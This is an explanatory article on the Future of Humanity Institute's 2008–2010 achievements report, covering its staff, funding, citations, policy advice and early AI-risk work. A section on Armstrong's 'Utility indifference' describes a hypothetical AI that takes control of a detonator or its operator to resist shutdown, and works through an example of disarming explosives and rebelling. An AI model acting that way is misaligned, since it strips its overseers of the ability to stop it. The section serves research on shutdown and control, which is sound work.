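# The Future of Humanity Institute's Achievements Report for 2008–2010

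## What was the Future of Humanity Institute in 2010, and what is this report?

In its Achievements Report for 2008–2010, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a small research group at the University of Oxford, listed its books and articles, lectures, media appearances, visitors, policy advice and events from about two years of work. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 and directed it until the university closed it in April 2024. By then it was known mainly for its work on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. In 2010 it had at most four paid researchers, one of them on leave, and for much of the period covered it had two.

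### Origins

The money came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had turned to writing about the future. In 2005 he gave Oxford what was then the largest donation in its history. According to *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (Ough, 2025), Bostrom heard of Martin's plans from Julian Savulescu, another young philosopher interested in human enhancement, and made his case for a share of the donation to the university's development office. According to institute lore, he won Martin over at a donors' dinner, but Bostrom told Ough that there was no single turning point.

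Martin's gift set up the James Martin 21st Century School, which funds research that spans Oxford's departments. He gave US$100 million, according to the Oxford Martin School's *The 21st Century School Matched Funding Challenge* (2009). FHI's share was small, and Ough writes that it was enough for a few people for three years. FHI belonged to both the School and the Faculty of Philosophy. According to Anders Sandberg's *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), its role in the School was to look out for long-term, overarching issues while the other institutes took on narrower topics. Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist, joined FHI in January 2006 and stayed to the end. He warns that his history is one member's perspective and is neither complete nor unbiased. In summer 2010 the School shortened its name to the Oxford Martin School, as its *Newsletter* (2010) announced. By that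 winter FHI was one of its thirty institutes and programmes.

Accounts of the founding differ by a few months. Issa Rice's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* puts it in June 2005. November is the more usual date, and FHI's own budget years and first achievements report both start then. The two dates are easy to reconcile if the School came first and the group's work began in the autumn. Oxford was already interviewing Sandberg in July.

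### What FHI worked on

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) announced four research programmes on its first web page: global catastrophic risks, the maximising of human potential, the ethics and public perception of human enhancement, and the impact of future technologies. Rice notes that Bostrom instead divided the work into three streams in a speech at FHI's welcome event: human enhancement, global catastrophic risks, and better methods for studying very large questions. The three-part division is more convenient because two of the original four programmes were about enhancement. Sandberg uses much the same division in his history.

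Human enhancement is the use of drugs, devices or genetic change to raise human abilities above their normal level. In an interview with Smith for *The modern make-over* (2006), Bostrom gave familiar examples, including anabolic steroids in sport and caffeine to put off sleep. FHI's research focused on cognitive enhancement, meaning improvements to memory, attention and other mental abilities.

The Future of Humanity Institute defined a global catastrophic risk, on the website for its July 2008 conference on the subject, as one that seriously threatens human well-being on a worldwide scale. Bostrom defined an existential risk in 2002 as one that would end intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. A war that killed a tenth of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if civilisation recovered. Humanity could also suffer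 an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense without any disaster that anyone would notice, if it lived on in comfort but permanently lost its chance to develop further.

The methods stream dealt with how to reason about events that have no track record. One example on the launch page is the doomsday argument. According to this argument, humanity may not last much longer, because people alive today are unlikely to be among the very earliest humans who will ever live. Whether such an inference is sound is a question about probability and evidence, and the answer affects how much anyone should worry about every particular risk.

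Whole brain emulation means copying a brain's structure into a computer in enough detail that the copy works as the brain did. It does not fit neatly into any of the streams. FHI held a workshop on it in May 2007, and Sandberg and Bostrom published a technical roadmap in 2008.

Enhancement was the largest of the three streams in the early years, partly because funding was available for it. FHI's first major project was ENHANCE, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008. FHI and its neighbour, the Oxford Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, studied cognitive enhancement for the project. Sandberg says the group produced what the grant required and tried to protect some time for the questions it cared about more. He also says the cognitive enhancement work began to wind down around 2010. The Achievements Report therefore covers the last years in which enhancement was still a leading subject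 at FHI.

### Staff

The best evidence on FHI's size is a passage from the report itself, which survives because Kaj Sotala (2011) copied it into *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*. He posted this comparison on the web forum LessWrong on 25 September 2011, when he was trying to decide whether to donate to FHI or the Singularity Institute (SIAI), an American non-profit that worked on AI risk and is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

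FHI asked readers to bear in mind that it had been "understaffed for much of this period". Rebecca Roache, a research fellow who worked on the ethics of enhancement and new technology, had been on maternity leave for the past year. Eric Mandelbaum, whom FHI had picked from more than 170 applicants, had been in the job for only two months. FHI wrote that its research staff had therefore consisted of Bostrom and Sandberg for half of the two years.

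The claim is roughly right. If FHI wrote this in August 2010, Roache's leave began around August 2009 and Mandelbaum arrived in June 2010. FHI therefore had two researchers for about ten months, a little under half of the period. Before that it probably had three or four. Rafaela Hillerbrand, a fellow who worked on decisions under risk, left in October 2008, and Sandberg remembers that the early institute had only three salaried researchers besides the director.

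Longer staff lists from these years can be misleading because they include research associates, whom FHI did not pay. Sotala found this in FHI's annual report for 2008–09, and Carl Shulman explained the arrangement in a comment under the same post. The economist Robin Hanson was paid by George Mason University, and the philosopher Toby Ord by an Oxford college where he taught. Ough counts Ord among Bostrom's first selections, but that does not have to mean FHI employed him from the beginning.

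FHI was not unusually small for the field. Sotala notes that SIAI paid salaries to three people in both 2008 and 2009.

### Money

FHI's finances are harder to establish than its staffing, and one often-repeated figure is an estimate. David Althaus, another reader, collected the numbers in the comments under Sotala's post. According to FHI's own documents, its budget was £203,665 for the year from November 2005 and £263,113 for the following year.

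For October 2008 to September 2009 Althaus had no total. What he had was a list of donations in the annual report:

| Donor | Amount |
|---|---|
| Philanthropist 1 | £161,308 |
| Bright Horizons Foundation | £46,072 |
| Philanthropist 3 | £13,435 |
| Philanthropist 2 | £9,392 |
| Others | £780 |
| **Total** | **£230,987** |

FHI also said in the annual report that about half of its budget came from the James Martin 21st Century School and about half from a few philanthropists. Althaus doubled the donations and got about £462,000, or about $711,000. Sotala then gave the dollar figure in his post as FHI's funding for the year.

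The estimate is reasonable, but "approximately" allows a wide range. The total budget was about £385,000 if donors supplied 60% of it and about £577,000 if they supplied 40%. This affects Sotala's comparison with SIAI, whose 2009 revenue he gives as $628,000. FHI had more money than SIAI if the split was even, but slightly less, around $590,000, if donors supplied 60%. Donations received in a year also may not have been spent in that year.

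Using salaries of about £50,000 for the director and £45,000 for a research fellow, Althaus estimated a wage bill of roughly £180,000 and could not see where the other £280,000 had gone. Shulman attributed the gap to overheads: payments to the university and the faculty for the use of facilities, conferences, travel, and pension contributions. Overheads must explain part of the gap, but the total may also have been lower than £462,000.

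Althaus found another oddity in the earlier figures, which seemed to show that FHI had spent only £135,815 of its £263,113 in 2006–07. The most likely explanation is that the spending figure covers only part of the year. It probably comes from FHI's first achievements report, which is dated 18 July 2007, about four months before the budget year ended. At the same rate, FHI would have spent a little under £200,000 over twelve months, which still leaves a gap, but a much smaller one.

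One anonymous philanthropist gave 70% of the donations, which on Althaus's estimate was about a third of FHI's budget. The School supplied another half (it ended its direct funding in 2012, according to the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute*). An institute that depends so heavily on two funders has to look for grants, which are tied to particular subjects. Bostrom complained on LessWrong that for lack of unrestricted money "we have to chase academic funding pots", and that this pushed FHI into work less relevant to the problems it cared about. He was also appealing to potential donors, so his complaint should be treated with some caution, but Sandberg, who no longer had funds to raise in 2024, remembers the period in much the same way.

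No budget for 2010 has been found. Rice, citing the Achievements Report, says the institute received "about 10" philanthropic donations from private individuals over the two years the report covers, but gives no amounts.

### The report and its date

FHI had been reporting on itself almost from the start. Rice lists these documents before the Achievements Report for 2008–2010:

- three issues of a *Bimonthly Progress Report*, in April, July and October 2006 (so in fact quarterly)
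- a fourth issue in April 2007, with "Bimonthly" dropped from the title
- the first achievements report, for November 2005 to July 2007
- an annual report for 1 October 2008 to 30 September 2009.

None of the reports in this series covers the year or so after July 2007. The annual report and the Achievements Report both cover the year to September 2009, so adding their figures together would count much of the same work twice.

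Rice dates the Achievements Report only as "likely" 2010. The staffing passage suggests August 2010, give or take a few weeks, because Mandelbaum joined FHI in June 2010 and had been there for two months when FHI wrote it. This is consistent with the list of books, which includes the paperback of Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias*, published on 21 June 2010. The report existed by 16 May 2011, the date of a copy in the Internet Archive. Some citations date it to 18 July 2007, but that is the date of the first achievements report.

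FHI described the period under review as "the past two years", which, counting back from August 2010, began in August 2008. The "2008" in the title therefore probably means the last months of that year.

We can only guess who FHI wrote the report for. The School is one plausible reader, since it paid half of FHI's bills and, as Sandberg recalls, wanted its institutes to show how their research could change the world. FHI also took care to excuse its thin staffing, as it might in a document meant for funders.

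The report is now hard to find. After the Future of Humanity Institute closed, its *Archived Papers* preserved technical reports and other pieces that were hard to find elsewhere, but not the early self-reports. This account of the Achievements Report's contents therefore relies on two secondary sources, Sotala's post and Rice's timeline.

The two accounts leave out different things. Sotala wanted to know what his money would buy, so he recorded concrete outputs and deliberately left out fundraising and hiring. He quotes FHI at length on staffing and visitors, but otherwise mostly gives totals and selected examples. Rice was compiling a timeline, and used the report for particular events, websites and donations. He generally left out policy advice because there was too much of it to tell which items mattered. His timeline needs some care because its entries mix facts from FHI's documents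 with added description. For instance, the entry on the ten or so donations says they helped fund "AI safety", but it quotes only the words "about 10" from FHI.

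## What did the report claim, and how much do its counts show?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) reported a lot of activity for such a small staff. According to *A better future through innovation*, in the university newsletter Catalyst, Oxford arranged its Impact Report 2025 in five stages: inputs, activities, outputs, outcomes and impact. These terms can also be used to sort what FHI reported. Roughly, inputs are what an institute receives, activities are what it does, and outputs are what it produces. Outcomes are what other people do differently as a result, and impact is the good or harm that follows.

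The table applies these stages to FHI's figures. The number of donations comes from Rice's timeline, and everything else comes from Kaj Sotala's *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*.

| Item | Number | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Private donations | about 10 | Input |
| Academic visitors | no total, three named | Input |
| Invited lectures and conference talks | 95 | Activity |
| Media appearances since January 2009 | about 100 | Activity |
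| Groups or events that received policy advice | 23 | Activity |
| Organised events | 3 | Activity |
| Books | 3 | Output |
| Highlighted journal articles | 22 | Output |
| Chapters in academic volumes | 34 | Output |

A lecture could also pass for an output, but nothing in the list is an outcome or an impact.

Only one of the three books was new. *Human Enhancement*, a collection edited by Julian Savulescu and Bostrom, counts twice, in hardcover and in paperback. The third is the paperback of *Anthropic Bias*, which Bostrom first published in 2002. FHI left out *Global Catastrophic Risks*, the collection Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković, although Rice dates it to 15 September 2008, within the two years. The list of events also omits FHI's July 2008 conference of the same name, so FHI may have assigned the book to that month. Two of the three events FHI did list were about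 cognitive enhancement, and the third was about governing under uncertainty.

### Citations

Sotala looked up the publications on Google Scholar in September 2011, about a year after FHI wrote the report. The 22 articles had 59 citations in total, and 39 of those were to *Cognitive Enhancement* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2009). *Cognitive Enhancement* surveyed ways of improving the mind and the questions they raise about authenticity, the good life, the role of medicine, and regulation. Of the other 20 citations, five were to an article on very small probabilities of disaster, and none of the remaining articles had more than three.

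Bostrom put a draft of *Cognitive Enhancement* on his website in 2006. The journal received the manuscript that August, accepted it in March 2009 and published it online in June. Other researchers therefore had five years to cite it, not two. Bostrom and Sandberg presumably also did most of the work on it before the period under review began.

The low numbers for the other articles are weak evidence that they failed. The journal took two years and seven months to accept *Cognitive Enhancement*. If someone had replied to an FHI article in early 2010 through a journal that slow, the reply would have come out in the autumn of 2012, a year after Sotala did his count. Sotala himself doubted that the figures meant much, and he warned that Google Scholar includes self-citations and some pages that should not count. The subject probably affected the counts too, because many bioethicists were writing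 about enhancement in 2009 but few academics were writing about human extinction.

The editors of the journal *Risk Analysis* later gave their best-paper award to "Anthropic Shadow", a 2010 article by Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, although it is unclear whether FHI included it among the 22. "Anthropic Shadow" argues that we are likely to underestimate the risk of some kinds of catastrophe, because nobody would be here to study the record if one had happened recently. Rice also counted the works on Google Scholar that mention FHI by name. There were 53 from 2008, 48 from 2009 and 50 from 2010, then 88 from 2011 and 496 from 2020. FHI's academic profile was therefore flat during the reporting period and grew afterwards. Some of that growth came from FHI hiring more people, since authors name their employer on their papers.

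### *Probing the Improbable*

Suppose a safety study concludes that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of destroying the world. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argued that it would be naive to adopt that number as it stands. Whoever wrote the study could only calculate the chance of disaster on the assumption that their own argument was sound. Call the disaster X, and let A mean that the argument is sound. The study gives P(X | A), the probability of X given A. What we want to know is P(X), and by the rules of probability:

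P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

The second half of the sum is the risk that remains if the argument is wrong, and the study leaves it out.

The authors illustrate this with invented numbers. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster.

- The first term is 0.999 × 0.000000001, or just under one in a billion.
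- The second term is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the study's own figure. Nearly all of this risk comes from the possibility of a mistake, so calculating a lower probability would barely reduce the total. The legal paper *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives an example from FHI's conference on global catastrophic risks, where the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. With the same invented chances of error, the total would still be one in a million.

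The correction matters only for very small probabilities. If a study puts the risk at 10%, an extra one in a million makes no practical difference.

Ord and colleagues started from retractions to estimate how often scientific arguments are flawed. One analysis of biomedical papers estimated that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Ord and colleagues treated this as a lower bound because many flawed papers are never retracted, though they allowed that the rate of flawed papers may be lower in the hard sciences.

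They also divided the ways of going wrong into three:

- **Calculation.** NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.
- **Model.** The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had left out a reaction involving lithium-7.
- **Theory.** Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He could not have allowed for the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered.

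The chance that an argument is sound is the chance that its theory is adequate, times the chance that its model is adequate given the theory, times the chance that its calculations are correct.

Their main case was particle colliders. Before the RHIC, an American collider, started up, physicists had put the risk of its turning the Earth into "strange matter" at less than two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far more than the estimated risk. The safety case did contain a mistake. It treated the survival of the Earth and Moon under natural cosmic rays as evidence of safety, but observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however rare survival is. The RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out. Their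 corrected figure was even lower, under one in a trillion per year, so this mistake had not hidden a danger.

For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable level of risk. Destroying the Earth would kill 6.5 billion people, not counting future generations. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster has to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the chance of a flaw in the safety argument is only one in ten thousand, the chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15%, and they saw no good argument that it was. They praised the newer safety analysis, by Steven Giddings and Mangano, for its three layers of argument, each needed only if the one before failed, but they did not think it should settle the question.

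The authors also replied to several objections:

- *An error could just as well mean that the true risk is lower.* In general it could, but when the estimate is already close to zero there is almost no room below it.
- *No argument is ever certain, so nothing could ever pass the test.* A second, independent argument reduces the chance that both are wrong, and the remaining risk can become small enough to accept.
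- *The reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil.* Nobody knows of any way in which dropping a pencil could end the world, so not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two cancel out.
- *The article might itself be wrong.* Even if there is a 90% chance that it is, the one-in-a-billion estimate should still rise to about one in ten million.

The weak point is P(X | not A), the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed. If that is also one in a billion, the total stays at one in a billion however bad the argument was. The result therefore depends on how dangerous the experiment would look to someone who had never heard the case for its safety. The authors admitted that we have very little idea of this number, and put the burden of proof on those who would set it low. That seems right to me for strange matter, where physicists had described a specific way it could cause disaster.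 It is less convincing where the danger is only that something unknown might happen.

The article also shows why FHI's totals are hard to interpret. Its three authors gave a talk on it at the July 2008 conference, posted it online that October and published it in the *Journal of Risk Research* in 2010. One piece of research can easily count as both a talk and an article. Of the three, only Sandberg was on FHI's payroll throughout, so dividing the totals by FHI's two to four salaried researchers exaggerates how productive each of them was.

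### Policy advice and press

Either Bostrom or Sandberg advised each of the 23 groups or events on FHI's policy list. Those Sotala picked out include the UK Home Office, the Prime Minister's Office of Singapore, the World Economic Forum, IARPA (which funds research for American intelligence services), Sweden's institute for infectious disease control, the insurer If and the trading firm Jane Street Capital.

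It is impressive that such bodies wanted to hear from a group this small. But advice can mean anything from a year on a committee to an afternoon's talk, and it may not change any decision. To show that FHI influenced the Home Office, for example, we would need to know what the Home Office had been planning, what FHI told it and what it then did differently, and none of this is known.

Oxford later had a strong reason to find evidence of exactly this kind. Universities submit case studies of impact to the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's periodic audit of university research, and good marks bring in money. For the 2014 audit, Oxford's philosophers submitted one on Bostrom's work on existential risk, University of Oxford's *Predicting and Understanding Risks to Our Future Life*. Oxford wrote that his advisory roles had led to "a large impact on policy". These are the main examples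 from 2009 and 2010:

| Whom Bostrom advised | What followed, according to Oxford |
|---|---|
| A Royal Society meeting on biomedical risk, 2009 | The Royal Society published a report, which later circulated at a US presidential commission on bioethics |
| A World Economic Forum council on catastrophic risks, 2010–11 | The council proposed an international mechanism to identify and prevent such risks |
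| Amlin, an insurer, 2010 | Amlin gave £900,000 for joint research with FHI on systemic risk |
| Booz Allen, BAE Systems and a US State Department forum, 2009–10 | Nothing specific |

Amlin is the best of these examples, because the company spent a lot of money after hearing the advice. But the money went to more research by FHI, and the two didn't announce the project until 2013. The other two examples can be traced only as far as documents. Members of the presidential commission cited Bostrom several times, but in the passage Oxford quotes from their summing-up, they only call the day "rich in input" and say they heard about the value of understanding risk. Oxford names no government that adopted the World Economic Forum council's proposal.

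The case study does not mention the Home Office, Singapore or IARPA, perhaps because Sandberg advised them and the case study is about Bostrom. The only written supporting testimony came from a BBC education correspondent. The case study was the place for Oxford to mention any law or budget it knew Bostrom had changed by 2010, and it mentions none, so I doubt there was one. Oxford also credits his work with inspiring a research centre on existential risk at Cambridge, which would be a real outcome, but in academia rather than policy.

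The press figures are similarly limited. FHI made a hundred or so appearances, about five a month, in outlets ranging from the BBC and *Time* to a Kenyan radio station, but the list doesn't show how many people were listening or what they heard. The University of Oxford had audience figures for a few later pieces from 2012 and 2013, including a BBC article with 1.2 million readers in a day.

### The comparison with the Singularity Institute

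The Singularity Institute (SIAI) had no equivalent report, so Sotala put together its side of the comparison mostly from its blog.

| | FHI | SIAI |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 22 articles and 34 chapters | 15 papers |
| Citations by September 2011 | 59, for the articles | 1 |
| Talks and press | 95 talks, about 100 media appearances | not counted, but far fewer |
| Visitors | no total | 27 visiting fellows |
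| Events | 3 | 4 Singularity Summits, among others |
| Writing online | not counted | about a million words of essays, the "Sequences" |
| Revenue | about $711,000 (2008–09) | $426,000 (2008), $628,000 (2009) |

He found it hard to say who deserved his money. He wrote that FHI's accomplishments "seem a lot more impressive overall", but that SIAI concentrated more on AI. His comparison is if anything a little unfair to FHI, since it covers three calendar years for SIAI and about two for FHI.

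If the estimate of FHI's revenue is roughly right, money explains only a little of the gap of 59 citations to 1. SIAI did have less to spend on research than its revenue suggests. According to *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a study of its tax filings by someone deciding whether to donate, some of its income came from the Summits, which cost about as much to run as they brought in, and it reported a theft of $118,803 in 2009.

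In the comments under Sotala's post, SilasBarta objected to counting SIAI's visiting fellows. Visitors are an input, he wrote, and the list would look just as good if they had all done nothing. Nobody seems to have replied, though *SIAI—An Examination* partly answers him by listing a paper by one of the fellows. The objection applies equally to FHI, which named the philosopher David Chalmers among its distinguished visitors without saying, at least in the passage Sotala quotes, what came of the visit. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked at SIAI, credited the Summits with drawing Chalmers into the field, so both organisations could count him as a success.

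Another reader, JoshuaZ, thought FHI was clearly ahead on media coverage, and that much of the Summits' coverage was about the futurist Ray Kurzweil's version of the singularity, not SIAI's own concerns. Carl Shulman replied that FHI's coverage should be discounted too, because journalists often just wanted a quote from it on a peripheral issue. He added that the latest New York Summit had drawn an influential audience of nearly a thousand, who heard more substantial talks than the press reported. JoshuaZ called this a strong argument and shifted his view towards SIAI. He had also rated the Summits above FHI's small conferences, until JoshuaFox pointed out that Summits, unlike academic conferences, are meant to spread ideas to the public.

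Influence through blogs was the hardest thing to count. Sotala thought that the Sequences, which Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote for SIAI, might matter more than all the articles from both organisations together. An anonymous commenter replied that academics can cite a paper and still be taken seriously, but conceded that people may favour citations because they are "easier to count than converts". I think both points are right, and the second also helps FHI. In 2009, the well-known security blog Schneier on Security introduced *Probing the Improbable* to its readers in a post called *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events*, a year before the journal published the paper. The five citations that Sotala found would not include any readers who changed their minds about small probabilities because of that post.

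## What does the report reveal about early work on AI risk?

Artificial intelligence hardly appears in what survives of the Achievements Report. Two of the three events FHI listed were about cognitive enhancement, and so was its most-cited article. *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010* includes the roadmap for whole brain emulation that Sandberg and Bostrom published in 2008, but Kaj Sotala had to add it himself because FHI had left it out.

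Most titles among the 22 articles and 34 chapters are unknown, so a few may have been about AI. The best substitute is a much later publication list by the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which also includes work people did before joining. For 2008 to 2010, it has at least ten items on enhancement. On AI, it has the roadmap, a conference paper by Robin Hanson on the economics of brain emulation, and Stuart Armstrong's technical report "Utility indifference". None of these is a journal article. Bostrom had published on superintelligent machines in 2003, before FHI existed, and several more articles followed in 2012, so 2008 to 2010 looks like a lull in publishing on AI.

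FHI's publishing practices explain part of this. FHI says its technical reports were for papers too brief, too technical or too far from mainstream interest for a journal, so a count of books, articles and chapters would miss them. But FHI does not seem to have been strict about format, since Issa Rice's *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* cites the Achievements Report in its entry on a 2009 blog post by Bostrom about moral uncertainty. If FHI had thought of AI as its main subject, it would probably have found room for a 130-page study.

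FHI's *Global Catastrophic Risks* has a chapter on AI, but SIAI's Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote it. The book's website gives its publication date as 3 July 2008, not September as Rice has it, which would explain why FHI left it out.

### The 2008 survey

FHI held its conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford from 17 to 20 July 2008, and asked participants for their best guesses at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported the median answers. These are the main ones:

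| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Any cause | not asked | not asked | 19% |

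Participants' median estimates put AI level with nanotechnology weapons as the most likely cause of extinction, well ahead of nuclear war. AI was also unusual because the estimate for a billion deaths was the same as the estimate for extinction. For nuclear war, the estimate fell from 10% for a billion deaths to 1% for extinction. Medians from separate questions can't be combined exactly, but participants seem to have thought that an AI capable of killing a billion people would probably kill everyone.

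The respondents were mainly academics who worked on at least one of these risks, and all of them had chosen to attend a conference about catastrophe. Sandberg and Bostrom did not state how many people answered. They excluded blank answers, but some people may have left a blank to mean zero, in which case the true medians are lower. They also warned that people tend to give a higher total when someone breaks a risk into parts for them (unpacking bias) and to overrate whatever comes easily to mind (the availability heuristic). Both biases seem likely at such a conference. The 5% estimate is therefore poor evidence about AI itself, though it does show that people in FHI's circle already ranked AI among the worst dangers in 2008.

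On 21 July, the day after the conference, FHI and Oxford's Policy Foresight Programme held a workshop for academics and policymakers that gave AI little attention. *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (Tickell, 2008) describes the discussion. In his opening talk, Bostrom mentioned "general artificial intelligence" in a list of the new book's subjects, then talked about smallpox, uranium and stockpiles of food. The workshop's main recommendations to government covered enriched uranium, biological weapons, adaptation to catastrophes and better forecasting, but not AI.

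This may be because nobody had a policy to recommend. The survey had also asked what policymakers should do, and the suggestions on AI, nanotechnology and cognitive enhancement conflicted. Some participants wanted governments to avoid funding these technologies, while others wanted crash programmes to make sure that the right people got them first.

### The emulation roadmap

In the roadmap, which grew out of FHI's 2007 workshop, Sandberg and Bostrom set out to identify the technologies emulation would need and the main unknowns.

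They started from the idea that copying a brain does not require a theory of intelligence. If we know what each small part does and how the parts connect, a simulation of them all together should behave as the brain did. This turns a scientific problem into three engineering problems: scanning a brain finely enough, converting the scans into a model of its cells and connections, and running the model on a large enough computer.

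The largest unknown was how much biological detail a brain emulation needs. Modeling which neurons fire and when might be enough, or the chemistry inside each cell might matter too. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing power required at each level of detail, from about 10¹⁸ operations per second for a network of firing neurons to about 10²⁵, ten million times as much, with the cells' metabolism included. Any forecast of when emulation will arrive therefore depends heavily on the level of detail required.

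An emulation would be a machine with human-level intelligence, and its owner could copy it or run it faster, so the subject is clearly relevant to AI. But the roadmap is mostly about whether emulation is feasible, not whether it is dangerous. It had 15 citations by September 2011, more than any of the 22 listed articles except *Cognitive Enhancement*. Those citations are evidence of interest in emulation, but only indirect evidence of interest in AI risk.

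### "Utility indifference"

Armstrong's five-page report *Utility indifference* (2010) deals directly with how to control a dangerous AI. Armstrong imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, while someone waits with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow it up if it turns against humanity.

A clever AI would take control of the detonator, or of the person holding it, before doing anything else. It would not need to fear death to do this. *Utility indifference*, an entry on the AI alignment website Arbital, explains that an agent that understands the world well enough will see that its goals will go unfulfilled if someone switches it off, and so it will resist.

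Armstrong wanted a method that works on an AI whose goals are too complicated for us to follow. He pointed out that making the AI value its own destruction exactly as much as a successful rebellion would require knowing how much it values rebellion, and if we knew that, we could just set that value to minus infinity.

His method starts with a chance event X, such as a quantum measurement, placed between the button and the explosives. Almost always X = 1 and the explosives go off. Very occasionally X = 0 and they don't. The AI has a utility function u, which gives every possible world a score. The correction then works as follows:

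1. Group together all the possible worlds that have the same history up to the moment of X. Call one such group E.
2. Split E into E₁, the worlds where X = 1, and E₀, the worlds where X = 0.
3. Work out the average utility of each part, weighting each world by its probability. Call these averages U(E₁) and U(E₀).
4. Replace u with a new function v. In E₁, v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀). Everywhere else, v = u.

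The average of v over E₁ is now U(E₁) − U(E₁) + U(E₀), which is just U(E₀). If p is the probability that X = 1, the AI's expected utility is

p × U(E₀) + (1 − p) × U(E₀) = U(E₀).

The probability no longer appears in the formula, so the AI gains nothing by changing it. Every world in E₁ gets the same correction, so the AI still ranks those worlds against each other as before.

Suppose an AI scores cooperation at 60, successful rebellion at 100 and its own destruction at 0. The explosives work 99% of the time. The effort of disarming them first lowers the AI's score by 10.

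| Plan | Expected utility under u | Expected utility under v |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 60 | 60 |
| Disarm the explosives, then rebel | 90 | 90 |
| Rebel and ignore the explosives | 0.01 × 100 = 1 | 100 |

The original AI disarms the explosives and rebels. Under v, the worlds where the explosives destroy it score 0 − 0 + 100 = 100, so the AI no longer gains anything by disarming them. It rebels openly, and the humans destroy it 99 times out of 100.

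The correction has a serious drawback. If the AI in the same example cannot reach the explosives, then under u it compares 60 with 1 and cooperates because the explosives deter it, but under v it compares 60 with 100 and rebels. The correction makes the AI easier to destroy but removes its reason to behave, which is a bad trade if the guards might be slow to notice a rebellion.

More generally, an AI with Armstrong's correction would plan as if X were certain to be 0. It would accept a bet that pays £1 if the explosives fail and costs £1 million if they work. It would also spend nothing on repairing broken explosives, because it plans only for the case where they don't go off.

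Armstrong himself also pointed out that if the AI became certain that X could not be 0, the correction would involve dividing zero by zero. He therefore preferred a quantum measurement to an event the AI might learn to predict. He also worried about an AI that rewrites its own code. He thought it would normally have no reason to drop the correction, but he could not prove this, and he noted that the AI might instead raise the value of rebelling in worlds where X never happens.

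In a forum version of the idea, *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, Armstrong explained why he would change the AI's goals rather than make it believe that the explosives will never work. He said that changing its beliefs would have the same effect, but would leave the AI believing something impossible. It would still prefer the explosives to fail, so it might find out what we had done and act to change its beliefs back. He also suggested a gentler use of indifference, for an AI that only answers questions. Its answers would pass through a process with a tiny chance of erasing them before anyone saw them. If the AI were indifferent to whether this happened, it would have no reason to choose its answers for their effect on the reader.

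Getting an AI to accept shutdown was still an open problem in 2025. One proposal from that year was to train agents to prefer one course of events to another only when both are the same length. Under some further conditions, such an agent ignores the chances of an earlier or later shutdown, much as Armstrong's AI ignores p. Unlike Armstrong's method, this doesn't require anyone to write out and edit the agent's utility function.

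### LessWrong

LessWrong opened in February 2009 and had received more than a million unique visitors by the end of 2010. Both FHI and SIAI claimed credit for it. Sotala gave SIAI all the credit because Yudkowsky had largely created the site and Sotala was not sure what FHI had contributed.

Carl Shulman answered him in the comments: "Primarily endorsement, a link, and Robin Hanson's writing on Overcoming Bias". Hanson had started Overcoming Bias, an earlier blog, in November 2006 with some support from FHI. Yudkowsky wrote for it, and its first list of contributors also included Bostrom, Sandberg and Rebecca Roache of FHI. Rice likewise describes FHI as a sponsor of LessWrong whose direct contribution was minimal.

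Sotala's decision therefore seems fair. FHI helped the older blog, and an Oxford institute's endorsement presumably helped a new and rather eccentric website. But Hanson was an unpaid associate, and he posted on the older blog rather than on LessWrong. FHI can reasonably claim to have helped bring together the people who later used LessWrong, but it deserves very little credit for the site itself.

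### The dispute over FHI's focus

Some prospective donors thought too few of FHI's staff worked on the risks they cared about. In a comment on Sotala's post, David Althaus objected that several researchers did not seem interested in existential risk. He cited Eric Mandelbaum, who had written on Locke's answer to a seventeenth-century puzzle about blindness. He added that similar things could be said of Roache. In an earlier LessWrong discussion, another reader had said that only Bostrom and Sandberg, and perhaps Hanson, seemed to do research related to AI risk. He expected much less than half of any extra money to go to such work.

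Bostrom replied there, complaining about having to chase academic grants. He added that it would be unfortunate if donors held FHI's less relevant work against it, since their donations would free it from having to do that work. Someone asked how much of an unrestricted donation would go to research that a person with SIAI's views would consider highly relevant. Bostrom answered "A high fraction", and possibly more than all of it if FHI's conferences drew outside researchers into the field.

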